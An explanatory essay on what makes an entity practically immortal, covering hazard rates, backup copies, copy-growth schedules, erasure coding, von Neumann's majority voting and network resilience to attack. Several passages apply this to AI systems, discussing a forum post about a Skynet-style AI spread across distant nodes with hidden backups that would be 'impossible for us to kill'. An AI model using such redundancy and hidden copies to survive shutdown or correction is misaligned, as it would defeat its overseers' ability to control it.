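# What makes an entity practically immortal

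## What practical immortality means

An entity is practically immortal when its chance of permanent destruction is so low that no foreseeable local damage or attack would end it. The entity may be an organism, a species, a computer network, an archive or an AI system. Local damage includes a fire, a flood, a war in one region or the failure of one machine. A practically immortal entity may still end someday, and it can lose parts all the time as long as the losses never add up to its destruction. Writers on the subject usually attribute practical immortality to four properties: the entity's parts can work alone, they are far apart, it keeps hidden backups, and it improves faster than its adversaries.

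### Survival and death

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) defines survival without relying on biology, so the definition can cover both a species and a hard drive. A subject survives for as long as it remains in some stated condition, and once it leaves that condition it never returns. Eubanks calls this change "death" whether or not the subject was alive. In his example, a computer died but the data on its hard drive survived.

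An entity is dead only if its condition is permanent. A network that goes offline for a week and then comes back has not died, and neither has a species that shrinks to fifty animals and recovers. An observer therefore sometimes can't tell death from a long interruption until afterwards.

People use "immortal" to mean at least four different things. An entity that does not age has the same chance of dying next year however old it is, and that chance may be large. An entity that is hard to destroy has a small chance of dying now, but that chance may grow later, as it does for a healthy child who ages. An entity is restorable if something can bring it back after its working form is gone. The only copy of a manuscript, kept in a good safe, is hard to destroy but impossible to restore, while a text file on a cheap memory stick is easy to destroy but can be restored from a duplicate elsewhere.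 The fourth meaning is existing for infinite time, which none of the other three properties guarantees. Practical immortality requires a very small chance of permanent loss over a long but finite period, and an entity can achieve this by being hard to destroy, by being restorable, or by a mixture of the two.

### The hazard rate, and why not ageing is too little

The hazard rate is the chance of being destroyed in the next unit of time, given survival so far. NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for this instant and may change in the next. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the formula h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the probability of failure by time t and f(t) is the corresponding density. Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives H(t), and the chance of surviving that long is S(t) = e^(−H(t)). If the hazard stays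 at a constant value λ, this becomes S(t) = e^(−λt).

NIST notes that engineers use the hazard rate only for the first failure of things that nobody repairs. For repairable systems, they use a rate of failures instead. An entity that can be restored from backups is repairable, so its hazard rate makes sense only if "failure" means the final failure, after which it is never restored. Eubanks meets this condition by insisting on permanence.

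Someone with a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year would have a median lifetime of ln 2 / 0.0001, or about 6,900 years. This hazard is about the risk of death for a ten-year-old girl in the Illinois Department of Human Services' life table, *WAG 25-03-12*, and is close to the lowest risk at any age in childhood. The chances of surviving for a given time at this hazard, and at one a hundred times smaller, are as follows:

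| Years elapsed | At 1 in 10,000 a year | At 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 1 in 10^43 | 36.8% |

Cutting the hazard by a factor of a hundred makes every lifetime a hundred times longer, but the probability of surviving forever is still zero in both columns.

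An entity that does not age can still have a short life if accidents are frequent. In *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, the zoologist Peter Medawar (1952) imagined a laboratory with 1,000 test-tubes that never grow more fragile. Accidents break 10 per cent of them each month, and a steward replaces the losses. Medawar called such a population "potentially immortal". After some years it settles into a pattern of 100 tubes less than a month old, 90 between one and two months, 81 between two and three, and so on. The median tube lasts between six and seven months, and fewer than one in five hundred reaches the age of five years.

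Naked mole-rats show something like this pattern. Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2024), in *Five years later, with double the demographic data, naked mole-rat mortality rates*, analysed 6,893 captive naked mole-rats that had reached maturity, 755 of which had recorded deaths. The risk of death did not rise with age, and the estimate never exceeded 1 in 10,000 per day in any age band. A constant risk at that level would give a median lifetime of about 19 years, by the same arithmetic as before but with days in place of years. The estimated risk was lower, and estimated survival at 35 years was 55.5 per cent. Critics of an earlier version of the finding had pointed to missing early records. Ruby and colleagues found the same constant risk in data gathered entirely after that first analysis, though they claim statistical robustness only up to about 18 years of age. They also attribute part of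 the low risk to good husbandry, and a mole-rat that does not age could still be killed by something like a fire.

At the other extreme, a lifespan can have no upper limit and still be short, because the yearly risk of death stays constant but very high. In one statistical model of extreme old age, by Rootzén and Zholud, life has no upper limit, but people past 110 have roughly a 50% chance of dying each year. *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (2018) accepts the model for the sake of argument and calculates that a 110-year-old's chance of reaching 150 is one in 2^40, just under one in a trillion.

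Eubanks, and Sandberg and Armstrong in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012), agree that an entity facing a constant hazard has zero probability of surviving for ever, however small the yearly risk. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes refining this to an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. This allows different hazards to be compared (doubling the hazard squares the infinitesimal), but it doesn't improve the odds of surviving any finite period.

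An entity can have a chance of surviving for ever if its hazard keeps falling fast enough. In one of Eubanks's examples, the probability of surviving the first year is p, the second year p^b, the third year p^(b²), and so on, with b below 1. Multiplying all the years together gives p^(1/(1−b)). With b = 0.6 the exponent is 2.5, so the risk over the whole infinite future equals the risk over two and a half years at the starting level. It is hard to find a mechanism that lowers the hazard without end. Making more and more copies is one candidate, and Sandberg and Armstrong prove that even slow growth in their number can suffice if the copies fail independently. They also acknowledge that the universe may eventually stop supporting matter stable enough to hold information. A low hazard over a stated period is therefore a better standard for judging real things than existing for ever.

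### A vocabulary, with family photographs

Suppose a family wants all 20,000 of its photographs to survive. Each of the family's disks has a 5 per cent chance of failing within the year, and for now nobody replaces a failed one.

Spreading something out can make it more fragile. If the family puts half the pictures on one disk and half on another, it has two nodes, which are physically separate parts that each work without the other. But it has no redundancy, because it has no nodes or copies beyond those it needs. All the pictures survive only if both disks do, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a single disk.

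If each disk holds all the pictures, the family has two copies. A copy is an instance complete enough to preserve the collection on its own. The collection is now lost only if both disks fail, so the chance of losing it falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If the family uses one disk and leaves the other unplugged, the unplugged disk is a backup, an inactive copy from which a working one can be rebuilt.

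The figure of 0.25 per cent holds only for independent failures, where the loss of one disk does not change the chance of losing the other. If both disks are in the same house, and the house has a 0.5 per cent chance of burning down that year, the total risk rises to about 0.75 per cent, most of it from the fire. A third disk in the house lowers the risk to a little over 0.5 per cent, but no number of extra disks there can bring it below 0.5. The fire is a common-mode failure, a single cause that destroys or disables every copy together. Keeping one disk in another town prevents a house fire from destroying every copy, but does not protect against a fault in the software that writes to both disks.

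A yearly average can hide this difference. Suppose someone owns a thousand copies of something, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destroyed each year. If the failures are independent, the owner loses about one copy a decade and can replace it. If the hazard is a catastrophe that destroys every copy about once every 10,000 years, the owner loses nothing until it strikes and then has no copies left. Each copy faces the same odds in both cases. *Shattered* (2000), a critique of Medawar's test-tubes, similarly objects that constant random breakage is a bad stand-in for famine, drought, predation, disease and accidents, each of which affects a population differently. The critique concerns the evolution of ageing, but the objection applies here too. The constant-hazard formula is a baseline, and real threats differ from it in ways that determine whether an entity lasts.

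### Four properties and four threats

Three of the four properties appear together in *Why AIs will be impossible for us to kill*, a forum post by funkervogt. The post starts from Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films, and describes a mind running on ten computers in ten buildings across a continent, each doing a tenth of the processing and holding a tenth of the memory. Ten more computers serve as backups, far from the first ten and from each other. Each backup copies the data of one working computer every hour and takes over if that computer stops responding.

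Each property answers a different threat:

- Semi-autonomous parts answer the loss of a part. The rest carries on while the entity finds a replacement.
- Large distances answer a regional disaster, which would otherwise take neighbouring parts together.
- Hidden backups answer the loss of all active copies. The hiding matters when somebody is looking for them; against a flood, a backup in plain view on high ground does just as well.
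- Improvement answers an opponent that learns. Such an opponent, or adversary, looks for weaknesses and changes its methods when they fail.

In the post's design, no computer holds the whole mind and each node backs up only its partner, so losing both members of a pair within a short interval permanently erases a tenth of the memory. This design does not support the post's conclusion that an attacker would have to destroy all the nodes almost at once. Two nodes picked at random have a one in nineteen chance of being a pair, but an attacker who knows the pairings needs to find only two machines to cause this loss. Whether the loss kills the mind or only damages it depends on the condition chosen at the start.

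Improvement, which the post does not mention, differs in kind from the other three because it addresses threats that adapt. Buying a second hard drive does not make the first more likely to fail. But an extortionist who encrypts people's files can learn to attack the backups first if victims use them to recover. An entity that does not improve faces a rising hazard from such an opponent, even if its parts never wear out. *Shattered* singles out predation as a force that evolves, and many infections evolve too.

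### What is supposed to survive

NIST leaves it to the reliability engineer and the customer to define what counts as a failure. People can likewise define what counts as an entity's death, and when they disagree about whether something is immortal, they usually have different entities in mind.

An individual test-tube in Medawar's laboratory is unlikely to last long, but the stock of test-tubes lasts as long as the replacements do. Medawar then let the tubes reproduce, which turns the stock into a set of lineages, chains of ancestors and descendants that can persist even though every member dies. He compared ageless tubes that breed at 10 per cent a month with tubes that breed at 11 per cent and burst at the age of two years. The bursting tubes multiply slightly faster (about 1.01 offspring per tube over a lifetime, against exactly 1), so a lineage can gain from a change that is fatal to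 its members. The great age of a lineage is therefore little evidence of how long any individual in it can last.

A body of information is easier to preserve than an individual, because any accurate copy will do. Eubanks notes that an original oil painting is an exception, because its owner cares about that particular canvas and would not accept even a perfect reproduction. Whether a copy would preserve a person or a mind is disputed, and the philosopher Susan Schneider's phrase "functional immortality" is part of that debate.

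To keep working, an agent needs hardware, energy and some way of acting on the world, as well as its information. The weights of an AI model, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it behaves, can sit intact on a disk that no computer ever reads again. The agent has then not survived, even though its information has. This distinction matters when interpreting the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's claim that digital minds are immortal. funkervogt suggests that machines short of resources could switch themselves off and wait for revival. By Eubanks's definition, such a machine is still alive only if something eventually revives it, so its survival depends on whoever or whatever is still running.

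## How many copies survival takes

The family with the photographs cut its yearly risk from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent by adding one disk. The same calculation shows how many copies an entity needs to last much longer. Suppose that time passes in equal periods, such as years, and that each of N copies has a probability μ of failing in any one period, independently of the others. At the end of each period, the owner replaces the failed copies from a surviving one, so every period starts with N copies. The entity ends only if all N copies fail in the same period, which has a probability of μ^N.

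### A fixed number of copies

The chance of surviving T periods is (1 − μ^N)^T, and the average wait until the end is 1/μ^N periods. For disks with a 5 per cent yearly chance of failure, the numbers are as follows:

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them in a year | Average time until that happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 20 years |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 400 years |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 8,000 years |
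| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 3.2 million years |
| 7 | 1 in 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion years |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | about 10 trillion years |

Each extra disk makes the expected lifetime twenty times longer. To keep the total risk over T periods below a small value ε, the owner needs about log(T/ε) / log(1/μ) copies, rounded up. Holding the risk to 1 per cent takes seven disks over a million years and nine over a billion.

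Almost all of this benefit comes from replacement. If the family bought ten disks and never replaced any, the last one would fail after about 58 years on average. Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying takes much less time than the usual gap between failures, so an owner who is slow to notice a failure gets less protection than the table shows.

Ecologists have found a similar pattern in animal and plant populations. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews models in which individuals are born and die by chance in a stable environment. In these models, the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of individuals the environment can support. Large populations should then practically never die out on ecological timescales. Real ones do, mainly because bad years and other dangers affect many individuals at once.

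### What surviving for ever requires

With a fixed number of copies, μ^N is a constant hazard, so the entity has no chance of surviving for ever. The number has to increase, or the risk to each copy has to fall. If N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the chance of surviving every period is the infinite product

P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

P is above zero exactly when the yearly risks μ^N(1), μ^N(2), μ^N(3) and so on add up to a finite number.

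If the sum of the risks is infinite, P is zero, because 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x) and P is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum. If the sum is finite, the risks from some period onward add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, so the entity has better than even odds of surviving from that period on. It also has some chance of getting through the finite number of earlier periods, as long as it holds at least one copy in each, so P is above zero.

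An entity has a chance of surviving forever only if its yearly risk of destruction falls toward zero fast enough. If the risk is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving T years is 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero as T grows. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below one half.

Eubanks gives a simple schedule that works. Someone keeps data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second and three in the third, and goes on adding one drive a year in independent locations while rebuilding any that fail. The chance of surviving for ever is (1 − μ)(1 − μ²)(1 − μ³)…, and this product settles down quickly:

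| End of year | Survival at μ = 0.5 | Survival at μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.890 |
| For ever | 0.289 | 0.890 |

Nearly all the risk of losing the data comes in the first few years, when there are few drives. Even on drives as bad as those in the middle column, data that survive the first ten years have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Starting with five drives and then adding one a year would raise the chance of surviving for ever from 29 per cent to 94 per cent.

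### Why logarithmic growth is enough

Adding a drive every year is far more than necessary. Sandberg and Armstrong show that there is no slowest schedule that works. Given any successful schedule, the owner can hold the stock at its current size for one extra period, which multiplies P by one more number between 0 and 1 and leaves it above zero. They do find a very slow schedule that works, N(t) = log_a(t), where log_a(t) is the power to which one must raise a to get t. With this schedule, the entity gains one copy each time its age multiplies by a.

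The proof begins by rewriting the risk in period t:

μ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a μ) = 1/t^c, where c = ln(1/μ) / ln(a).

The first two expressions are equal because the logarithm of each to base a is log_a(t) × log_a(μ). If a lies between 1 and 1/μ, then ln(a) is positive and smaller than ln(1/μ), so c is greater than 1. In the sum 1 + 1/2^c + 1/3^c + …, every term after the first fits under the curve 1/x^c to the right of x = 1. The area under that curve is 1/(c − 1), so the sum is finite, at most 1 + 1/(c − 1), and P can be above zero.

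If a equals 1/μ, then c = 1 and the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. A larger a makes the sum grow even faster, so some logarithmic schedules are too slow.

The formula needs two small changes to be usable. First, the number of copies must be rounded to a whole number. Rounding down removes less than one copy, which multiplies each risk by less than 1/μ, so the sum stays finite. Second, because log_a(1) is zero, the formula gives no copies in the first period, and the entity would be lost immediately. Adding one copy in every period fixes this.

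If μ = 0.1, a must be below 10, so adding one copy for every tenfold increase in age is just too slow, but adding two is enough. An entity that starts with one copy and adds two for each tenfold increase has 13 copies after a million years, whereas under Eubanks's schedule it would have a million. After 13.8 billion years, the present age of the universe, it has 21. Its chance of surviving for ever is about 66 per cent, and most of the danger comes in the first three years, when it has only one copy. Keeping three more copies throughout cuts the chance of ever losing every copy from about a third to about 1 in 2,500. Surviving for ever requires growth, but its probability depends largely on the number of copies in the early years.

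### How fast the entity must copy itself

The owner has to replace failed copies as well as add new ones. Sandberg and Armstrong give the required rate of copying as N(t + 1) / (μN(t)), which falls over time towards 1/μ. This appears to be a slip. Of the N(t) copies at the start of a period, μN(t) fail on average and (1 − μ)N(t) survive. To reach N(t + 1) copies, each survivor must turn into N(t + 1) / [(1 − μ)N(t)] copies on average, counting itself. That rate falls towards 1/(1 − μ).

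The corrected and printed formulas differ greatly when copies are reliable. At μ = 0.1, the corrected rate approaches 1.11, or one new copy for every nine survivors, while the printed rate approaches 10, or nine new copies for every survivor. Both rates approach 2 at μ = 0.5, so checking only that value would not reveal the error. The error does not affect the paper's conclusion that the necessary rate is bounded and declines.

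These are averages, and an owner who always copied at the average rate would eventually lose everything. The copying would only keep the stock level on average, so after a run of bad luck shrank the stock, nothing would push it back up. *Stochastic extinction* (Tremblay, 2026) cites a 1939 result by Feller that a living population that only holds steady is certain to die out eventually through chance. In the models that Ovaskainen and Meerson review, a population whose members average exactly one offspring each, even when uncrowded, lasts for a time that grows only as the square root of its size, so making it four times larger only doubles its expected life. The exponential benefit of extra copies requires spare capacity to rebuild the stock after losses. If only one copy in ten survives a bad year, the owner must make nine new copies for each survivor before the next year begins.

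### When the risk to each copy falls

Dangers may also decline as an entity gets older, for instance because its owner learns to make better disks. Suppose the risk to each copy in period t is k/t^α, where k is a constant and a larger α means a faster decline. If the owner replaces failed copies every period, the chance that all N fail in period t is k^N / t^(αN). These chances add up to a finite number whenever αN is greater than 1, so any fixed number of copies above 1/α is enough. At α = 0.5, the owner needs three copies. At α = 0.1, the risk to each copy halves only when the entity's age multiplies by 1,024, but eleven copies are still enough.

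Sandberg and Armstrong conclude instead that for α below 1, the number of copies must grow at least in proportion to (1 − α) log(t). They measure time in units that lengthen as the risk falls, so that a copy faces the same risk in every unit, and then apply the result for constant risk. But that result assumes that failed copies are replaced once per unit. At α = 0.5, the unit grows in proportion to the square root of the entity's age, so an owner who replaced failed copies every year at the start would replace them only once a century by year 10,000.

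The paper's answer is correct for an owner who relaxes maintenance as the danger recedes and whose growing stock makes up for the longer gaps. It overstates the number of copies needed by an owner who keeps checking every year. The paper also states that a single extra copy is enough at α = 1. This is true with replacement every period, since the summed risk for two copies is k²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is finite. But it does not follow from the paper's change of time units, under which the stock would have to grow as the logarithm of the logarithm of t. For α above 1, even a single copy has some chance of lasting forever under both approaches.

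An entity that cannot copy itself, or that would not accept a copy as its own survival, depends entirely on a falling risk of destruction. Eubanks's model of a falling hazard, in which the chance of surviving year t is p^(b^(t−1)), fits this case. The chance of surviving for ever is p^(1/(1 − b)), and he calls the exponent the "years at risk". With p = 0.99 and b = 0.9, the entity has ten years at risk and a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ever. This requires it to cut its hazard by a tenth every year, so that its risk of destruction in year 100 is about 1 in 3.4 million. If the hazard in year n instead falls in proportion to 1/n², the entity has about 1.64 years at risk. If it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/n^1.1, the entity has about 10.6.

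By the same measure, Eubanks's schedule of one extra drive a year has 1.79 years at risk when μ = 0.5 and 1.11 when μ = 0.1. Both figures are close to 1/(1 − μ), because each new drive multiplies the yearly risk by μ, just as each year of improvement multiplies the hazard by b. When μ = 0.5, adding a drive halves the risk of total loss. To match this without copies, an entity would have to halve its hazard every year by finding and avoiding dangers.

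### Copies that share a fate

The calculations so far depend on copies failing independently. Sandberg and Armstrong offer a simple model in which only some do. Out of M copies, a fraction r always survive or fail together, perhaps because they orbit the same unstable star, while the rest fail independently. The group that fails together protects the entity no better than a single copy would, so the chance of losing every copy in a period is μ^(1 + (1−r)M).

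To be as safe as an entity with N independent copies, this one needs (N − 1) / (1 − r) copies in all. Suppose the target is the safety of ten independent copies:

| Fraction sharing one fate | Copies needed | How they divide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | a group of 9, plus 9 independent |
| 90% | 90 | a group of 81, plus 9 independent |
| 99% | 900 | a group of 891, plus 9 independent |

In each row, nine independent copies plus one member of the group would be just as safe. An owner who knows which copies would be lost together should spend money on separating them before buying more. Without that knowledge, the owner needs many more copies, but only a fixed multiple of the original number, so logarithmic growth is still enough.

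The same reasoning covers other forms of dependence, such as the risk that a large collection of backups might attract terrorists. If matching N independent copies takes a number of copies proportional to N², the stock has to grow as the square of a logarithm, which is still very slow. If the number needed rises exponentially with N, the stock has to grow appreciably, roughly in proportion to time, though the required rate of copying still declines towards the rate that just replaces lost copies. The copying rate stops declining only if the number needed rises as the exponential of an exponential. All of this assumes that adding copies can bring the total risk as close to zero as the owner likes.

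That assumption doesn't hold for a common-mode failure with a constant yearly chance, such as Eubanks's example of a giant comet. As with the house fire, the yearly risk of losing every copy can't fall below that chance, however many copies there are, so surviving for ever is impossible. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such dangers to dominate in practice.

Some dangers common to all the copies come from the copying system itself. The software that detects failed copies may miss one, or it may replace a good copy with a faulty one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent management systems and treating them as copies too, with a higher system that replaces faulty ones. The number of management systems should also grow with the logarithm of time, so the whole structure becomes a tree that slowly grows taller. They concede that a flaw in the design of the whole tree, or an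 outside danger that reaches every part of it, could still destroy it.

Adding members to a population protects it less when they all face the same dangers. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that when random good and bad years strongly affect all members, the average time to extinction grows only as a power of the population's size. The classical derivation of this result is reliable only for populations that barely replace themselves, and they describe fast-growing populations as an open problem. In another model they review, bad conditions last so long that the risk of extinction no longer depends on the population's size.

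### The physical limit on copying

Physics, unlike mathematics, limits how fast the number of copies can grow. Nothing travels faster than light, so all the copies made in a given time must lie within a sphere whose radius is the distance light travels in that time. Each copy also needs some minimum amount of matter and energy. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that the number of copies can grow at most as the cube of time. They also consider a computer that makes copies one after another on a single tape, where the number can grow only in proportion to time. Logarithmic growth is well within both limits.

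The expansion of the universe imposes a stricter limit by capping the total number of copies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe lie within that distance. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals from Earth will ever pass only about 2 × 10^21 stars. With one copy per star, an entity following the schedule above for μ = 0.1 would take about 10^(10^21) years to run out of stars.

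Replacement between groups of galaxies would become impossible much earlier. Ord estimates that in roughly 150 billion years, the space between groups will be expanding so quickly that light can no longer cross from one to the next. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on what advanced civilisations might do in the far future, puts the isolation of our own group at about 100 billion years. After that, each group can replace losses only from its own surviving copies. Its limited matter also limits how many copies it can hold, so it will eventually lose them all unless the risk to each copy keeps falling. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that groups will become isolated in this way only if the expansion keeps accelerating towards an exponential rate or beyond. Ord notes that this is the most widely accepted model but that some evidence casts doubt on it.

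Energy may run out as well. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy, however the universe expands, unless exotic gravitational effects intervene. Hibernating for increasingly long periods would save energy, but the sleepers would need an alarm clock that never fails, and every alarm clock has some chance of failing. They add that if a cosmological constant (an unchanging energy of empty space) drives the universe's accelerating expansion, space never cools below a certain temperature, and life can't run colder than that without spending energy on refrigeration. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* replies that the temperature keeps falling under alternatives to a cosmological constant, and that life could then continue indefinitely in many cases. But Krauss and Starkman claim that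 their limit on recoverable energy applies in every cosmology, including those with no minimum temperature.

If the supply of energy is finite, copying cannot by itself make an entity last for ever. Suppose each replacement uses at least some fixed amount of energy. If an entity keeps N copies and each has a constant risk μ of being lost in any period, it has to replace about μN copies every period, which over an infinite future requires infinite energy. The expected number of replacements is finite only if the risk to each copy falls so fast that its sum over all time is finite. But in that case a single copy, never replaced, would already have some chance of surviving for ever. Extra copies can therefore greatly improve an entity's chance of lasting for ever, but only if a single copy already has some chance of doing so.

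## Parts that keep working when others are lost

An entity with one surviving copy still exists, even if that copy is on a disk in a drawer. Continuing to work through a disaster is harder. The remaining nodes must together hold enough of the entity's information, stay connected to each other, and be able to operate without instructions from the lost nodes.

### Paired backups and pooled backups

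In funkervogt's design, each of ten working nodes has its own backup. The post gives no failure rates, so suppose that each of the twenty nodes has a 0.1 chance of failing before the entity can replace it, independently of the others. Both nodes in a given pair then fail with probability 0.01. The chance of losing at least one pair, and so at least a tenth of the mind, is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. Without backups it would be 65 per cent.

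Most of the spare capacity is wasted because each backup protects only one partner. Here, twenty nodes are arranged in ten pairs, and each pair holds a different tenth of the data. If five nodes fail at random, there is a 48 per cent chance that they include both nodes of at least one pair. The fifteen nodes still running then have no copy of that pair's data.

Now suppose that any ten of the twenty nodes are enough to rebuild everything. The entity loses information only if at least eleven fail, which has a probability of

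C(20,11) × 0.1^11 × 0.9^9 + C(20,12) × 0.1^12 × 0.9^8 + … + 0.1^20,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes out of twenty. The total is about 7 in 10 million. The entity has the same number of machines and uses the same amount of storage as before, but its risk is about 135,000 times lower.

Erasure coding spreads data across several nodes so that it can be recovered when some of them fail. Suppose an owner wants to store the numbers 3 and 5 on four nodes. The owner treats them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2. The same line has height 7 at position 3 and height 9 at position 4, so the owner stores 3, 5, 7 and 9. Two points determine a straight line, so the owner can recover the original numbers from any two surviving nodes. Storing 3, 3, 5 and 5 would take the same space, but two random failures would destroy one of the numbers a third of the time.

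Ten pieces of data can be encoded as a polynomial curve of degree nine or less. Any ten points on the curve determine it, so the owner can store twenty points and recover the data from any ten of them. Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published codes of this kind in 1960. Practical versions do the arithmetic in a finite number system, which keeps the coded pieces as small as the originals.

| Arrangement | Storage, in multiples of the data | Chance of losing some of the data |
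|---|---|---|
| Ten nodes, no backups | 1 | 65% |
| Ten pairs | 2 | 9.6% |
| Any 10 of 13 nodes suffice | 1.3 | 3.4% |
| Any 10 of 20 nodes suffice | 2 | 7 in 10 million |
| Twenty complete copies | 20 | 1 in 10^20 |

Thirteen coded nodes are safer than twenty paired ones, but the paired design recovers faster. A paired backup can take over at once, while the entity can't use a coded piece until it has gathered nine others and decoded them all. Every change to the data also requires updating many coded pieces, and pieces from different versions of the data can't be combined. Coding therefore suits memory that changes slowly better than work in progress.

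Faster repairs help the coded design far more than the paired one. If the entity replaced failed nodes quickly enough to cut the chance from 0.1 to 0.01, the risk would fall about a hundredfold for the paired design and by a factor of about 46 billion for the coded design.

### Voting among unreliable parts

A wrong piece is harder to handle than a missing one. The code that survives ten missing pieces out of twenty can correct only five wrong ones, because the decoder also has to work out which pieces are wrong. Similarly, an owner with three plain copies can lose any two and still have the data, but can correct only one wrong copy.

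The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could compute reliably when every part sometimes errs. In lectures that appeared in print in 1956, he proposed giving the same input to three identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. The component that counts the votes can err too. If each machine is wrong with probability η and the vote-counter errs with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability

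η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each of the three machines has a probability η of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. When the machines err 10 per cent of the time and the vote-counter errs 1 per cent of the time, the result is wrong 3.7 per cent of the time. Putting three such results to another vote reduces the error to 1.4 per cent, and further rounds reduce it to about 1.03 per cent. It can't fall below 1 per cent, because the last vote-counter can still err. If vote-counters err more than one time in six, repeated voting moves the chance of a wrong result towards 50 per cent.

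Von Neumann's construction for a general machine roughly triples the number of components for each step in the machine's longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps, which he considered unremarkable, takes about 2 × 10^76 components, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

He therefore proposed a second method, multiplexing, which has no final vote-counter. A bundle of wires replaces each wire in the machine. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on, and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, another set of components shuffles the wires and compares them in small groups, which pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. With components that err 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about 3 of every 10 billion.

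Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each firing every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to limit errors to one every eight hours. Bundles a quarter larger would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. He judged this impractical with the technology of his day, but not absurd for something as finely built as a brain.

The shuffling is needed because the mathematics holds only if errors fall at random among the wires. Without shuffling, a machine that feeds its output back into its input can preserve its own errors. Gács (1986) extends this work and points out that information held anywhere during a computation decays unless something actively maintains it.

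### Finding a way through a damaged network

Votes and coded pieces are useless if they can't reach the nodes that need them. In *On Distributed Communications*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Baran (1964) studied how a network could keep communicating after a nuclear attack. He counted a station as surviving only if it was not destroyed and could still communicate with the largest group of surviving stations.

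His simulated network was a grid of 324 stations, 18 by 18. He measured its redundancy by comparing the number of links with the minimum needed to connect all the stations. A network at level one has no spare links, and one at level three has about three times the minimum. He then destroyed stations at random with increasing probability.

If an attack destroys half the stations, no arrangement of links can keep more than the other half connected. Baran found that a redundancy of about three came close to this limit even under very heavy attack, and that further links added little. Each network also had a breaking point, beyond which it deteriorated rapidly. When all the stations were intact, links that were down half the time caused little loss.

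This result depends on the stations finding a route after the damage has happened. Baran compared this with a common alternative, in which each pair of stations has three separate routes chosen in advance. He found that even slightly unreliable stations or links caused a marked loss of communication in that design, because a route fails if any station along it fails. If each of ten intermediate stations has a 0.9 chance of surviving, the whole route survives only 35 per cent of the time, and at least one of three such routes survives only 72 per cent of the time. Stations that find a route after the damage can join the surviving pieces of different routes.

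A network can route messages flexibly without a central controller. In Baran's design, each station used recent traffic measurements to choose where to send a message next, and his simulations showed that this local control could route messages efficiently. A central controller would have given an attacker a single target whose destruction would disable the network.

Baran also estimated how many weapons it would take to cut a network in two by destroying 32 links. If each weapon had an even chance of destroying a link, an attacker would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, for a better than 90 per cent chance of cutting them all. An earlier version, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962), requires damage to each extra station or link to be roughly independent, the same condition that applies to extra copies.

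### Attacks on hubs

No station in Baran's grid matters much more than the others, but many real networks have hubs, which are nodes with far more links than most. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had its links spread fairly evenly. The other was "scale-free", meaning most nodes had few links and a small number had very many.

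Removing 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change the average distance, in links, between the remaining nodes. Most of the removed nodes had few links, so few routes went through them. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled the distance, and removing the most-linked 18 per cent or so broke the network into small clusters. The evenly linked network, which had no real hubs, responded in much the same way to both kinds of removal.

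*Nature* printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the paper the following January, and at least one of the original figures needs caution. The paper reports that the evenly linked network fell apart after losing about 28 per cent of its nodes, even when the nodes were lost at random. Standard theory gives 75 per cent for random losses. The nodes have four links each on average, so after a random fraction f fails, each survivor has about 4(1 − f) links to other survivors, and a large connected cluster persists as long as that number exceeds one. The scale-free network's weakness under attack does not depend on the 28 per cent figure.

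The team also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each an independently managed network such as a service provider's. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between nodes. Removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled that distance, and the map began to break apart when about 3 per cent were removed in this way.

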